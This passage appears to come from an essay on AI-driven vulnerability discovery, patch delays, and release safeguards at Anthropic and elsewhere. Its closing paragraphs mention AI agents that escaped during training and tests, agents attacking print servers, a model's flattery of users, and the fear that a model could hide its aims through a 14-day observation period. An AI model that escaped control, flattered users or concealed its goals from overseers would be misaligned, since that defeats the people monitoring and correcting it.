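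In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls the low number of patches "weird" and complains that Anthropic will not release the details. Anthropic says that many reports were recent, some patches go unannounced, and the volunteers are overloaded. This explanation is plausible, because companies repairing their own code with another Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with other models, and holding Mythos back delayed them less than it seemed to.

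The time lasts until someone else can offer the same ability without safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicts that many other companies will have models of this class within six to twelve months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it in October or November.

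Six months leaves little time to patch a serious flaw and get the patch installed. Anthropic says patching one takes two weeks on average, presumably counting only flaws that have been patched. By Moody's figures, organisations then take a median of 87 days to install a patch for a flaw that attackers are known to exploit. Together, these steps take about 101 days. Even if attackers wait the full six or seven months, a project has to learn of a flaw within the first 12 to 16 weeks for half of its users to be safe in time. For easier flaws, the gap gave no protection even in August, when the agents that attacked print servers were already running on an open-weight model.

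Developers also release new models before defenders have fixed the flaws the last one found. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after Mythos Preview. If each model finds flaws that its predecessor missed, the backlog of unpatched flaws will keep growing unless patching speeds up. AI may speed up patching, as it did for the companies repairing their own code, but hospitals would still have to install the patches.

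In November 2026 Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is work on making AI more capable. The wait is a small burden, and in some earlier cases it would have been long enough to notice the problem. OpenAI's staff noticed GPT-4o's flattery within three days, and OpenAI's alert in July came eight days after the break-in. But Anthropic's own incidents went unnoticed for three months or more, and Microsoft's update ran for over three months before its fault appeared. Cotra also fears that later models will be able to hide their aims, and such a model could behave well for 14 days.

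The 14-day wait applies to research, and the agents of 2026 escaped during training and tests, which developers have to run at some point to learn what a model will do. Anthropic would probably make the best use of the wait by searching the model's training records for early signs of trouble, which OpenAI did only after the July attack.
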